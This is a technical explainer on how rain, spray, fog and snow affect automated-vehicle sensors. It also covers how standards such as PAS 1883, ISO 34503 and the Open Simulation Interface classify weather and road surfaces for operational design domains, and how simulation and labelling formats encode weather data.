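# Adverse weather and automated vehicles: classification, data formats and road-weather perception

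## Why weather matters to automated vehicles

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do part or all of the driving. It depends on sensors that pick up light or radio waves from the surroundings and on tyres that grip the road. Adverse weather (rain, snow, fog, spray and similar conditions) interferes with both, and some of the interference continues after the weather has passed.

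Ten minutes after a heavy shower, a motorway can still be wet, with water standing in the wheel ruts, even though the sky is clear and a weather report for the area would give dry conditions and good visibility. A lorry can then throw up a white cloud of spray that hides its rear lights from a car in the next lane. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) lists four ways in which tyres produce this spray: a bow wave, a side wave, water that clings to the rubber, and water that the tread grooves pick up and fling out behind the wheel. The amount of spray depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and the depth of water on the ground, so it can last as long as the water does.

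*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) shows how spray affects software that detects other road users. Fine droplets scatter light and water builds up on the windscreen, so the camera image loses contrast. The software then reports nonexistent small objects around the rear lights or misses a vehicle completely, most noticeably at night. Laser scanners also pick up the droplets, and the software mistakes some of these returns for vehicles. These examples from recordings show that the errors happen, but not how often. SemanticSpray, a dataset released with *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023), gives some idea of how many laser returns spray produces. Its scans, recorded around vehicles on a wet surface and labelled by hand point by point, contain about four points on spray for every nine on a moving vehicle.

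During the drive, the air is clear apart from the lorry's cloud, the road is wet with standing water, and the sensors can detect nearly everything to the rear but very little beyond the lorry. None of these conditions can be reliably inferred from the others. Fog can hang over dry asphalt that offers full grip. Ice can form under a clear night sky through which a laser scanner works well, and mud on a lens can block a camera's view on a fine day. This is why standards put weather and road surface into separate classes, and why a vehicle has to check its own sensors as well as the weather.

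### Levels of automation

Whoever is driving, whether a person or an automated system, has to notice the spray. The usual scale for driving automation is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO publishes a technically equivalent version, which is due to be revised. The taxonomy divides the real-time work of driving into steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination.

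| Level | The system, while engaged | The person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or a momentary intervention at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task within set conditions | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to take over |
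| 4 | Does the whole task within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided | Is a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same, with no design limits on weather, place or time of day | Is a passenger |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3, 4 or 5 system is an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task without needing supervision. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance (SAE International's umbrella term is "driver support"), and a human driver must supervise throughout. Automatic emergency braking and stability control fall outside the scale because they act only briefly.

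In the cloud thrown up by a lorry, the level of automation determines who must respond. With driver assistance, the driver is responsible for noticing that the system has lost the lane or the vehicle ahead, even while looking at a phone. A Level 3 ADS prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4, the ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. SAE International requires a Level 5 ADS to cope only with conditions that a typically skilled human could handle, so the car may pull over and wait in a white-out, on glare ice or on a flooded road.

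An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. The level reflects how the manufacturer has divided the driving roles between the human and the system. Observers cannot infer it from performance, because a Level 2 system that goes a whole winter without a correction is still Level 2. This distinction separates two US cases. The robotaxi company Waymo's recall over flooded roads concerns an automated driving system (ADS), while the federal investigation of Tesla in low visibility concerns supervised driver assistance.

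### From sensors to steering

Most automated vehicles with a full sensor set combine cameras, lidar and radar. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) review all three in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*.

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. A lens focuses the light, a filter splits it by colour, an image sensor turns it into electrical signals, and a processor assembles the picture. The picture has enough detail and colour for software to tell a bus from a truck or a red light from a green one. The camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from geometry.

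Lidar measures distance with laser light. Most units send out a pulse and time its return. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so a return after 400 nanoseconds means a surface 60 metres away. The scanner repeats this in many directions to build a three-dimensional set of points. Spray adds clutter to these points. If a droplet 12 metres away reflects enough of the pulse, a return arrives after 80 nanoseconds and the scanner records a point where there is only water.

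Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures the range, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. It works without daylight, and bad weather affects it much less than it affects optical sensors. But its resolution is coarse, and signals that bounce off other surfaces on the way can produce false targets. Rain also affects radar somewhat, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes scattering by raindrops, clutter and signal loss along the path.

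None of these measurements is yet a car or a lane. That step is the work of learned perception, software that engineers train on large numbers of labelled examples until it can find objects, lanes and free space in new sensor data. Its output goes to a planner, which works out where the other road users are likely to move and chooses a path and speed. A controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. (Some recent designs merge several of these stages into one trained model, but information still has to travel from sensor to wheel.)

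Early errors also pass to later stages. Suppose the lidar returns points from the lorry's spray cloud and the perception software labels them as a stationary car. The planner has only the list of objects to go on, so it brakes hard for nothing, with real traffic behind. If the software instead misses the lorry, the planner may treat an occupied lane as free. Even with a perfect list of objects, calculating the stopping distance on wet asphalt requires an estimate of grip, which comes from other evidence.

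Combining the sensors helps because radar can still detect a lorry that the camera has lost. However, Possenti and colleagues point out that a system that blends its inputs well can hide the degradation without identifying which sensor is degraded. They also distinguish hardware faults from weather effects that look the same to the driver. A dead pixel or a failing laser is a fault as defined by ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics. Spray can degrade sensing even when every part is working as built. The companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, and engineers call the spray a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a working system.

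It is not well understood how much degraded sensor measurements worsen a vehicle's decisions. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that most research on adverse weather treats it as a sensing problem and stops at tasks such as detection. It describes the effect on later reasoning and decisions as "largely underexplored".

### The operational design domain

Most systems are designed for only some kinds of weather. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including types of road, speeds, places, times of day and weather. SAE International gives the example of a cruise control designed for fair weather on motorway-type roads. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a company may also set them for business reasons.

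The ODD is smaller than the world. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, calls the physical surroundings as a whole, with their terrain, roads, weather and traffic, the operational domain, and defines the ODD as a subset of it. The paper's example is a system that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each limit becomes a statement about one attribute that is either true or false at a given time and place:

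- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The vehicle is inside its ODD while all three conditions hold. If a designer added the weather limit "rain = none", the car behind the lorry would still meet this limit while driving blind into the cloud of spray. An ODD that covers only precipitation leaves out spray and the road surface, so the choice of attributes matters as much as the thresholds.

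ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, uses a third term, target operational domain, for the place where a company actually deploys its vehicles. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes it as the real-world conditions that an ADS may experience during deployment. *Target operational domain* (FAME, 2024) makes explicit that these can include conditions outside the ODD. For example, a robotaxi service designed for dry and wet roads might open in a city that gets snow on ten days a year. Snow would then be part of the target operational domain but outside the ODD, and the operator would need some arrangement for those ten days.

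With driver assistance, the driver decides whether to switch the system on or off in bad weather, but Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor the boundary of their operational design domain (ODD) themselves and not operate beyond it. That boundary is less sharp than the ODD's true-or-false statements suggest. SAE International allows that a brief change, such as a short stretch of hidden lane markings, need not count as leaving the ODD if the system can bridge it by using a map or following the vehicle ahead. If the markings stay hidden for longer, a Level 3 system prompts the person to take over. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* treats rain as both a component of the ODD and a typical trigger of perception problems, so a system may perceive poorly even in weather its designers expressly allowed.

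### Distribution shift

Weather can cause trouble for an automated vehicle even when nothing blocks the camera's view. On a clear morning after a night of snow, the camera delivers a sharp picture, but snow hides the lane markings and the kerb, and parked cars are white mounds against a white verge. A model trained on pictures of dark asphalt and painted lines has few familiar cues left. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

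Snow is one of many conditions that can differ from a system's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. A shift can also occur inside the operational design domain (ODD). Designers may declare that a system handles snow even though snow makes up only a very small share of its training data.

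In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images, using 12,424 from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The snow set has 496 images, with 2,371 cars and 778 people to detect. Detection scores fell across the adverse conditions, and the largest loss relative to clear weather, 62.9%, came at night.

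The team attributes the losses solely to the change of environment, which is probably too strong. The clear and adverse images come from different collections, so cameras, streets and labelling habits may also differ. Rarity in training may matter as well. The losses were largest for buses, and the training images contain 2,732 buses against 139,549 cars. The results do show how much a model's performance can drop in conditions it was not trained for, but a manufacturer that trains on winter data should expect smaller losses.

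### Weather and crashes in the United States

The main US figures on weather-related crashes among human drivers come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Its *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* reports an average of 744,911 weather-related crashes a year from 2019 to 2023, 12% of all motor vehicle crashes, with 268,239 people injured and 3,807 killed. The crash and injury numbers are estimates. Rain and mist account for 77% of the crashes and 74% of the deaths. Low visibility, which includes fog, smoke and blowing snow, accounts for 4% of the crashes but 13% of the deaths. That is about 15 deaths per thousand crashes, three times the rate for rain and mist.

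More recent numbers are available only for fatal crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 36,297 in 2024, of which 2,455 happened in rain, 365 in snow or sleet and 448 in other adverse weather. Together, these made up 9% of fatal crashes. The weather is unknown for another 1,399, and the 2024 data may still be revised.

The FHWA average counts only crashes that happen during adverse weather, so it excludes a crash on a wet road under a clear sky. An older edition, FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, also included crashes on slick pavement, and for 2005 to 2014 it gave 1,258,978 crashes a year, or 22% of the total. The newer figure is two fifths lower, but crashes did not necessarily fall by that much. The definition had narrowed, and in 2016 NHTSA had replaced its national crash sample with one whose estimates, as NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*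 warns, are not comparable with the earlier ones. Death counts come from a separate, longer-running census, in which USDOT's *ITS for Road Weather Safety* finds that weather-related deaths rose from 3,306 in 2010 to 3,722 in 2023.

None of these counts adjusts for exposure, the amount of driving that people do in each kind of weather. If 12% of all miles fell in bad weather, a 12% share of crashes would mean no added risk per mile. If only 4% did, the risk per mile would be three times the average. People also drive less and more slowly in bad weather. FHWA reports that heavy snow can cut average motorway speeds by 5 to 40%, and that traffic on main urban roads can thin by 15 to 30% depending on conditions and time of day. The crash figures therefore reflect human perception and caution, and do not measure how an ADS would perform on the same roads.

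## How standards divide weather and road surfaces into classes

The US crash counts group drizzle and cloudbursts together as rain, but an operational design domain (ODD) needs finer divisions. If engineers design a vehicle for light rain only, they have to define where light rain ends in terms that regulators, test-track operators and the vehicle's software can all apply. Standards bodies and national projects have drawn up classes for this purpose. They use similar terms but define them with different numbers, and they disagree on whether a wet road counts as weather.

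### ISO 34503 and its British origin

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which engineers usually cite as ISO 34503, sorts operating conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery elements stay in place, as roads and traffic lights do, while dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Weather belongs to the environmental conditions, which have four parts:

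- weather, made up of air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall
- particulates, the fine droplets and particles that hang in the air
- illumination
- connectivity, meaning data links and positioning signals

The drivable area surface is in a different branch, under scenery. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that national standards bodies voted on, explains that anything with a fixed location counts as scenery, even if its state changes, as a drawbridge's does. A wet road is therefore still scenery, in a changed state. This makes it easy to record "no rain" and "wet road" at the same time, as in the case of the car behind the lorry. However, a designer who fills in only the environmental branch will omit ice on the road.

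ISO 34503 drew on the first edition of PAS 1883, a British document (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a kind of standard that BSI can produce quickly. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out that first edition, whose steering group included the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory. According to BSI's *Operational design domain*, BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503, removing what the ISO standard had superseded and adding examples and more on the grammar of definitions. BSI released the 32-page guide in March 2025. According to the same source, its scope includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. A manufacturer would now take its requirements from ISO 34503 and use PAS 1883:2025 for help in meeting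 them.

ISO sells the full text of ISO 34503 for 159 Swiss francs. The free sample contains the contents list, the definitions and the opening clauses, but ends before the clauses on rainfall and snowfall. The outline of the weather branch given here therefore comes from ISO 34503, and the numerical bands come from PAS 1883:2020, which is free. The two documents differ in places. For instance, air temperature is only an optional extra in PAS 1883, while the 2022 ISO draft gave it its own heading before ISO moved it under weather. The rain bands show some sign of continuity, since the ISO draft defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm/h, the same figure as Khastgir.

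### Where the boundaries lie

Rain falling at 1 mm/h puts one litre of water on each square metre of road in an hour. Khastgir requires a designer to give the rainfall rate in mm/h and to state the period and area over which it applies, for example a one-minute average at a rain gauge. The names "light", "moderate" and "heavy" appear only in a note, and designers may choose other bands.

Khastgir classifies snowfall differently, with compulsory classes based on how far a person can see when snow alone is limiting the view. This is because snowfall rates are hard to measure, and because how quickly snow builds up on surfaces may cause more trouble than how quickly it falls.

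Fog is measured by meteorological optical range, the distance over which a parallel beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir asks for this distance in metres but does not divide it into bands. Wind is described by an average speed over two to ten minutes and a gust speed, which is the highest three-second average. Daytime is defined as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux.

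Simulation engineers often use another set of classes, from the Open Simulation Interface, a format for passing data between the parts of a driving simulation. ASAM, an industry association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, publishes the format. The format's *osi3::EnvironmentalConditions Struct Reference* lists eight fog and visibility classes and seven precipitation classes, including one for no precipitation.

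Two French schemes from 2022 contain no numerical boundaries. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from a directorate of the transport ministry, proposes which attributes to describe first. Hedhli and Jouve's *Operational Design Domain* (2022) is a fuller taxonomy for PRISSMA, a research project on automated shuttles and delivery vehicles. Hedhli and Jouve give units for most weather attributes and note that the scales still need refining.

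| Scheme | Rain (mm/h) | Snow | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAS 1883:2020, Khastgir | Light: under 2.5. Moderate: 2.5 to 7.6. Heavy: 7.6 to 50. Violent: 50 to 100. Cloudburst: over 100 | Light: visibility over 1,000 m. Moderate: 500 to 1,000 m. Heavy: under 500 m | Optical range in metres, no bands |
| Open Simulation Interface | None: under 0.1. Very light: 0.1 to 0.5. Light: 0.5 to 1.9. Moderate: 1.9 to 8.1. Heavy: 8.1 to 34. Very heavy: 34 to 149. Extreme: 149 and over | No separate classes | Dense: under 50 m. Thick: 50 to 200 m. Fog: 200 to 1,000 m. Mist: 1,000 to 2,000 m. Four further classes for clearer air, with boundaries at 4, 10 and 40 km |
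| PRISSMA, Hedhli and Jouve | Rate, drop size, opacity, speed and direction, no bands | Flake size, visibility, speed and direction, no bands | Droplet size, visibility and speed, no bands |
| French ministry, DGITM | Named, no bands | Named, no bands | Named, no bands |

The class boundaries for precipitation in the Open Simulation Interface come from a study of hourly precipitation across Germany. The boundaries for fog come from an American report on highway visibility, adjusted so that dense fog begins at 50 metres, the visibility at which German traffic law allows drivers to switch on rear fog lights. None of the works cited for these boundaries is a test of cameras, lidar or radar.

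The schemes also differ over road-surface condition. Khastgir lists icy, flooded, snow-covered and wet roads, standing water, mirage (because a shimmering surface can mislead sensors) and contamination such as leaves, oil or mud. Hedhli and Jouve have a similar list, with "muddy" and "normal" added, but they place it under environmental conditions, alongside weather. DGITM puts ice, rain and snow on the road under adhesion and gives them low priority because it considers grip a matter of the vehicle's mechanical performance. That choice is hard to defend for an ADS, which has to choose a speed that suits the available grip.

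Khastgir also separates standing water, which collects in a dip, from flooding, which happens when more water arrives than the drains can carry away. The distinction is based on where the water came from. Neither Khastgir nor the PRISSMA list gives a depth, so a vehicle cannot determine from the class alone whether it can drive through.

Fog has no consistent class either. PAS 1883:2020 treats it as a particulate. In the PRISSMA taxonomy, Hedhli and Jouve mention fog in the description of particulates, give its measurements under weather, and also list it as a lighting condition. They then exclude particulates as not relevant to the ODD. Someone converting a PAS 1883 definition to PRISSMA by matching headings could therefore lose the fog limit.

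### The same rain under two names

Rain falling at 8 mm/h is heavy in PAS 1883:2020, where the heavy band starts at 7.6 mm/h, but moderate in the Open Simulation Interface, where the moderate band runs to 8.1 mm/h. The two schemes use the same name only for rates of 0.5 to 1.9 mm/h (light), 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h (moderate) and 8.1 to 34 mm/h (heavy).

Using the same name for different ranges can spoil a test programme, even though the difference between the two upper limits for moderate rain, 7.6 and 8.1 mm/h, is smaller than the errors of most rain measurements. Suppose a manufacturer declares, in the British terms, that its vehicle can drive in rain up to and including moderate, and a supplier then runs simulations tagged as moderate in the Open Simulation Interface. A run at 8 mm/h is correctly tagged but outside the ODD, so if the vehicle fails, the two companies may argue about whether the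 failure counts.

The opposite error is worse. If the manufacturer declares light rain only, the upper limit is 2.5 mm/h, but simulations tagged as light stop at 1.9 mm/h. The vehicle may then go on the road without any tests in the top quarter of its declared range. The test report would not show the gap, because every run has the correct label.

Eclipse Foundation's *Environmental conditions* (2020), an entry in the issue tracker of the openPASS simulator, notes that the Open Simulation Interface and OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing test scenarios, interpret weather conditions differently, and requests a conversion between them. It is safest to pass on the precipitation rate in mm/h with its averaging period, and to include the class name only to help human readers.

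A smaller problem is that in PAS 1883:2020 a rainfall rate of exactly 7.6 mm/h is both the end of one band and the start of the next. The Open Simulation Interface avoids this by including the lower limit of each band and excluding the upper, so 8.1 mm/h counts only as heavy.

### The operational domain and the ODD

Classes can describe the weather outside or the weather that a vehicle can handle. *Operational Domain* (Hedhli and Jouve, 2023) distinguishes the operational domain, the conditions a system encounters on its current route, from the ODD, the conditions it may accept while operating safely. Engineers often confuse the two. In a concept paper for OpenODD, its planned machine-readable language for ODDs, ASAM calls this a misuse of terms.

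ISO defines the operational domain more loosely, as any set of operating conditions, which may be real or made up for a test. Beside the target operational domain, it names a current operational domain, which holds the conditions in the vehicle's immediate vicinity at this moment. Written as sets, with T for the target domain, C for current conditions and D for the ODD, the relations are short:

- the vehicle is inside its ODD while C lies within D
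- whatever is in T but not in D, such as the robotaxi service's snow days, needs extra arrangements

T can also lie wholly inside D. For example, a shuttle designed to handle snow might operate in a city that never has any. ISO allows for both cases and accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen in the target domain. It therefore calls for an ODD with an objective boundary and a vehicle that can carry out a fallback manoeuvre when it crosses it.

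In ASAM's usage, a driving feature has only one ODD, however many conditions that ODD includes, which matters particularly for weather. For example, a motorway feature that works in fair weather by day and by night has a single ODD covering both, because if it had separate day and night ODDs, it would be unclear which applied at dusk.

### Restrictive and permissive definitions

No list of weather conditions is complete, so an ODD definition needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. A restrictive definition excludes anything the designer has not expressly allowed, while a permissive one includes anything the designer has not expressly excluded. PAS 1883:2020, for example, has no hail class and mentions hail only as something a designer may add. If a definition does not mention hail, the vehicle may operate in a hailstorm only if the definition is permissive.

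The restrictive rule is the safer default for weather, but it makes the vehicle less available because any harmless condition the designer forgot to list would also stop it. A related rule in PAS 1883:2020 has a permissive effect. According to Khastgir, a designer who names a broad attribute must comply with everything beneath it, even the parts that the definition does not mention. A definition that allows rainfall without giving a number therefore includes a cloudburst. Accordingly, under the ISO draft, if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD must specify light rain.

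A definition can contain inclusions, exclusions and conditions. Khastgir uses a simple English form, "we allow" and "we do not allow", with the values in square brackets. The following example uses that form to set a weather limit for an imaginary motorway system, with invented numbers.

- Any weather or road surface not listed here is outside the ODD.
- We allow air temperature [4 to 40 °C].
- We allow wind [ten-minute average up to 13 m/s, gusts up to 20 m/s].
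- We allow rainfall [up to 7.6 mm/h, one-minute average at a rain gauge].
- We allow fog [optical range of 500 m or more].
- We allow road surface [dry, wet].
- We do not allow [snowfall, hail, freezing rain].
- We do not allow road surface [icy, snow-covered, standing water, flooded].
- While rain is falling or the road is wet, we allow speed [up to 80 km/h]. Otherwise we allow speed [up to 110 km/h].

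The exclusions are redundant here because the first line already covers them, but they help a human reader and would still apply if someone later made the first line permissive. "Dry" is an addition, since PAS 1883:2020 lists only surface conditions that cause difficulty. Without it, a restrictive definition taken literally would forbid a dry road.

On the motorway ten minutes after the shower, the rain has stopped and visibility is good, but there is standing water in the wheel ruts, so under this limit the vehicle is outside its ODD. If the ruts drain and the road is only wet, the vehicle is back inside its ODD at 80 km/h or less.

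A checklist cannot easily express a rule like the last line of the limit. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may use motorways only when it is not raining. A table with separate rows for motorways and rain would have a "yes" or "no" for each, but would not show that one depends on the other. Another example in PAS 1883:2020 sets a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. The ISO draft repeats this example with the same numbers in km/h, so neither pair is a recommendation.

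The prose form has its own risks, as a real case in the annex to PAS 1883:2020 shows. The Capri project ran an off-road trial of automated vehicles in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its limits, as Khastgir reports them, allowed wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light and moderate snowfall. The checklist version permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only". The prose version simply allows snow and standing water, with no mention of depth. A vehicle that followed the prose could enter water that the checklist forbids. (The rain limit, at 10 mm/h, falls in the heavy band but well short of its upper end, which is one more reason to give a number instead of a name.)

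### Weather classes as safety limits

Using a class boundary as a safety limit is risky because the rain at a vehicle can exceed the boundary while the average stays below it. ASAM requires a binary boundary on every attribute so that software can decide whether a condition is in or out. But Khastgir warns that rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, and that the rate at the vehicle may be far above the reported average. For example, if rain falls at 3 mm/h for 40 seconds and at 15 mm/h for 20 seconds, the average for that minute is 7 mm/h. This is within a limit of 7.6 mm/h, although the vehicle spent a third of the minute in rain at about twice the limit.

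A designer can make a boundary less strict by adding a duration to the definition. The ISO draft suggests, for example, allowing up to two minutes of heavy rainfall. The vehicle then doesn't have to stop for every short burst, but it must be able to handle heavy rain for two minutes, and that ability must be tested separately.

Snow classes are even harder to use because they depend on what a person can see. A driverless vehicle has no such person on board, and in a snowstorm at dusk nobody can easily tell how much of the lost visibility is due to snow alone. DGITM insists that the system must be able to observe the limits of its own ODD or rely on equipment outside the vehicle that can. It also points out that fog, rain and changes of light weaken the perception the vehicle needs to recognise those limits. ISO 34503 expressly leaves out how a vehicle checks its limits while driving.

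Rain rate, even when measured perfectly, omits much of what affects a vehicle. Many small drops and a few large ones can produce the same rate, and Khastgir notes that the effect on a vehicle's systems may depend on the mix of drop sizes. A designer may partly address this by adding the type of rain, which can be frontal, convective (showers, often intense) or caused by hills. Hedhli and Jouve list drop size, speed and direction, which is more informative but requires measurements that an ordinary rain gauge does not make.

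Spray has no entry in either taxonomy. The lorry's spray consists of airborne water droplets, so someone could class it with fog, but PAS 1883:2020 equates that class with mist and fog, and a weather station would report neither. A restrictive definition does not reliably close the gap because, as ASAM explains, an ODD can be complete only relative to its list of attributes, and that list can never be exhaustive. If spray is not on the list, the software has no value to check, and the vehicle keeps driving. Designers can add spray to the list, and they should do so for a motorway system.

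Khastgir tells developers to consider pairs of conditions as well, such as high rainfall with a strong breeze, because separate limits on each attribute would not cover them. Five rain bands, thirteen wind bands on the Beaufort scale and seven road-surface conditions make 455 combinations, without counting fog or darkness. No manufacturer will write a separate rule for each, so most ODDs have to treat attributes as independent and add conditions for the few pairs that engineers know to be dangerous.

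The most basic objection is that a meteorological class may have little to do with how much signal a sensor loses. We can roughly estimate this loss for fog. By the definition of optical range, the share of light left after a distance *d* is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*, where *V* is the optical range. A lidar pulse travels 100 metres to reach a wall 50 metres away and return. If laser light faded at the same rate as visible light, 22% of the pulse would remain at an optical range just under 200 metres, and 0.25% at 50 metres. The Open Simulation Interface classes both ranges as thick fog, although the remaining signal differs by a factor of about 90. A vehicle that works in one thick-fog test may therefore detect very little in another.

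In practice, laser light does not fade at exactly that rate. Khastgir cautions that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use the wavelengths people see, and that signal loss also depends on the size and make-up of the particles. A radar and a camera would need different class boundaries for the same fog.

### Comparing systems

Defenders of shared classes can accept these criticisms and still reply that the classes were meant for other purposes, such as procurement. Khastgir has in mind a city council that writes an ODD into a tender for an automated transport service. The council might receive three bids, one for light rain, one for moderate rain and one for rain up to 10 mm/h. If all three bidders use the bands of PAS 1883:2020, the limits are 2.5, 7.6 and 10 mm/h, and the council can compare them with local rainfall records. Without a common scheme, it would not know what rainfall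 rates the bidders meant by "light" and "moderate".

Later uses of ODD descriptions also need common attributes and units far more than common names, and they would still work if the upper limit of moderate rain changed. ASAM expects road operators to use the descriptions to warn vehicles off routes that would probably exceed their limits, and data scientists to compare two versions of an ODD to find out which test scenarios to add or drop. Hedhli and Jouve argue that it is easier to prove that a route suits a vehicle when the same taxonomy describes both.

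DGITM favours much the same division of labour. It wants standard descriptors and ways of measuring them, and under an approach it reviews, each designer chooses the level at which its own system stops. Designers could then base their limits on sensor tests and express them in shared units. This arrangement may also leave room for new attributes. Hedhli and Jouve chose theirs only for how well they describe the real world, and they note that functions based on AI may need others. One candidate is the share of lane markings still visible under snow, which may be more useful to know than the snowfall rate when a model was trained on bare asphalt.

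The reply makes declarations comparable, but not performance. Two shuttles may both be declared for rain of 10 mm/h, even though one detects a pedestrian in that rain at 60 metres and the other at 25.

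## Data formats for weather in tests, datasets and live road reports

An operational design domain (ODD) limit such as "rainfall up to 7.6 mm/h" is useful only if the software that checks it receives a rain rate. In a simulation, the rate comes from a scenario file. On the road, it may come from the vehicle's own sensors or from a roadside weather station, a fixed installation that measures air, precipitation, visibility and pavement state. A station's reading usually goes to a traffic centre first and may then reach the vehicle in a radio message. Each step has its own data format, and most of these formats were developed separately.

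Freezing rain on a bridge is hard to describe in any of these formats. The rain falls as liquid and turns to ice when it lands on a surface below 0 °C. A bridge deck loses heat from below as well as from above, so it can ice over while the road on either side is only wet. To describe this event fully, a format needs a rain rate, a surface state and a location that covers a stretch of road no longer than the bridge.

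### Formats for simulation

The current version of the scenario format OpenSCENARIO XML is 1.4.0, which ASAM (2026) released on 19 May. Its weather fields are all optional. ASAM's *Class Weather* lists air temperature in kelvins, atmospheric pressure in pascals, cloud cover in oktas (eighths of the sky), fog, wind, sun and precipitation. If a scenario leaves one of these out, that condition stays as it was. A test engineer who wants fog without rain after a shower therefore has to switch off the rain explicitly.

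Precipitation has a required type and an optional rate. ASAM's *Class Precipitation* gives the rate, `precipitationIntensity`, in mm/h with no upper limit, and deprecates an older unitless field that ran from 0 to 1. ASAM's *Enumeration PrecipitationType* has only `dry`, `rain` and `snow`, so an engineer has to enter freezing rain as rain at an air temperature below 273 K, and the simulator may or may not turn that into ice.

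ASAM's *Class RoadCondition* requires a `frictionScaleFactor`, which scales the grip of the road surface, and allows a `wetness` value. ASAM's *Enumeration Wetness* (2022) lists five wetness values: `dry`, `moist`, `wetWithPuddles`, `lowFlooded` and `highFlooded`, the last for water more than 5 cm deep. None describes ice or snow. An engineer can add those only as free properties, which another company's simulator may ignore. The format also allows a file to combine `highFlooded` with a friction factor of 1, which would leave the grip of a flooded road unchanged. ASAM's *Changes in version 1.4 compared to version 1.3* covers new vehicle types and traffic signals but no change to the weather or road classes.

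A related language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is slightly more flexible. ASAM's *Environment actors* defines separate fields for rain and snow, so a scenario can contain both at once. It has no field for freezing rain either.

During a simulation, the simulator's components exchange messages in the Open Simulation Interface format. A `GroundTruth` message holds the true state of the simulated world, and a `SensorData` message holds what a simulated sensor has detected. The weather block, `EnvironmentalConditions`, contains a rain class and a fog class, but no field for the exact precipitation rate or for distinguishing rain from snow. It also has a timestamp, air temperature, humidity and a `source_reference`, which can point to a scenario file or a sensor. The documentation forbids the value "unknown" in ground truth because the weather in a simulation must be defined.

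The interface describes the road surface in much more detail, lane by lane. ASAM's *osi3::Lane::Classification::RoadCondition Struct Reference* includes the surface temperature, the depth of the water film, the percentage of the road under ice, and the temperature at which the water on the surface would freeze. The freezing temperature is especially useful in winter because salt lowers it, so a salted bridge at −3 °C may be wet while an unsalted one at the same temperature is icy.

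| Quantity | OpenSCENARIO XML | Open Simulation Interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precipitation rate | Any value in mm/h | Class only |
| Precipitation type | Dry, rain or snow | None |
| Fog | Visual range | Visibility class |
| Air temperature | K | K |
| Road temperature | None | K |
| Water on the road | Five classes | Film depth in mm |
| Ice on the road | None | Percentage covered |
| Grip | Friction scale factor | None among the road-surface fields |
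| Where the road condition applies | Whole scenario | Each lane |

Each format covers most of what the other leaves out, which makes conversion between them awkward. Some months after the openPASS developers asked for a conversion, ASAM's guide to OpenSCENARIO 1.1 listed consistency with the interface's weather conditions as an improvement. However, a scenario with snow at 1.4 mm/h still becomes "light precipitation" in the interface, and a model that receives only this message cannot recover the rate or the type of precipitation.

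Newer versions of the interface are unlikely to fix this soon. By July 2026, ASAM listed version 3.7.0, from July 2024, among its previous releases. *What has changed*, ASAM's notes to a release candidate, mentions a new recording format, tail lights and road types, but no new weather field.

### Labels and ODD descriptions

Developers also need searchable tags on their recordings, for example to find every clip with rain above 5 mm/h. OpenLABEL, another ASAM format, stores such tags as well as the outlines that annotators draw around cars and people. ASAM released version 1.0.0 in 2021. The files are in JSON, a common text format, and the tags for driving conditions largely follow the British specification PAS 1883.

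In one implementation, from the labelling company understand.ai, the tag *Environment__PrecipitationIntensity* defines a value in mm/h and suggests names for the ranges, with the same boundaries as PAS 1883:2020. The software stores the value as a whole number, so drizzle at 0.4 mm/h has to be recorded as either 0, which means no rain, or 1. The tag also has no field for who or what measured the rain, so a search can't distinguish a rain gauge reading from an annotator's guess based on a wet windscreen.

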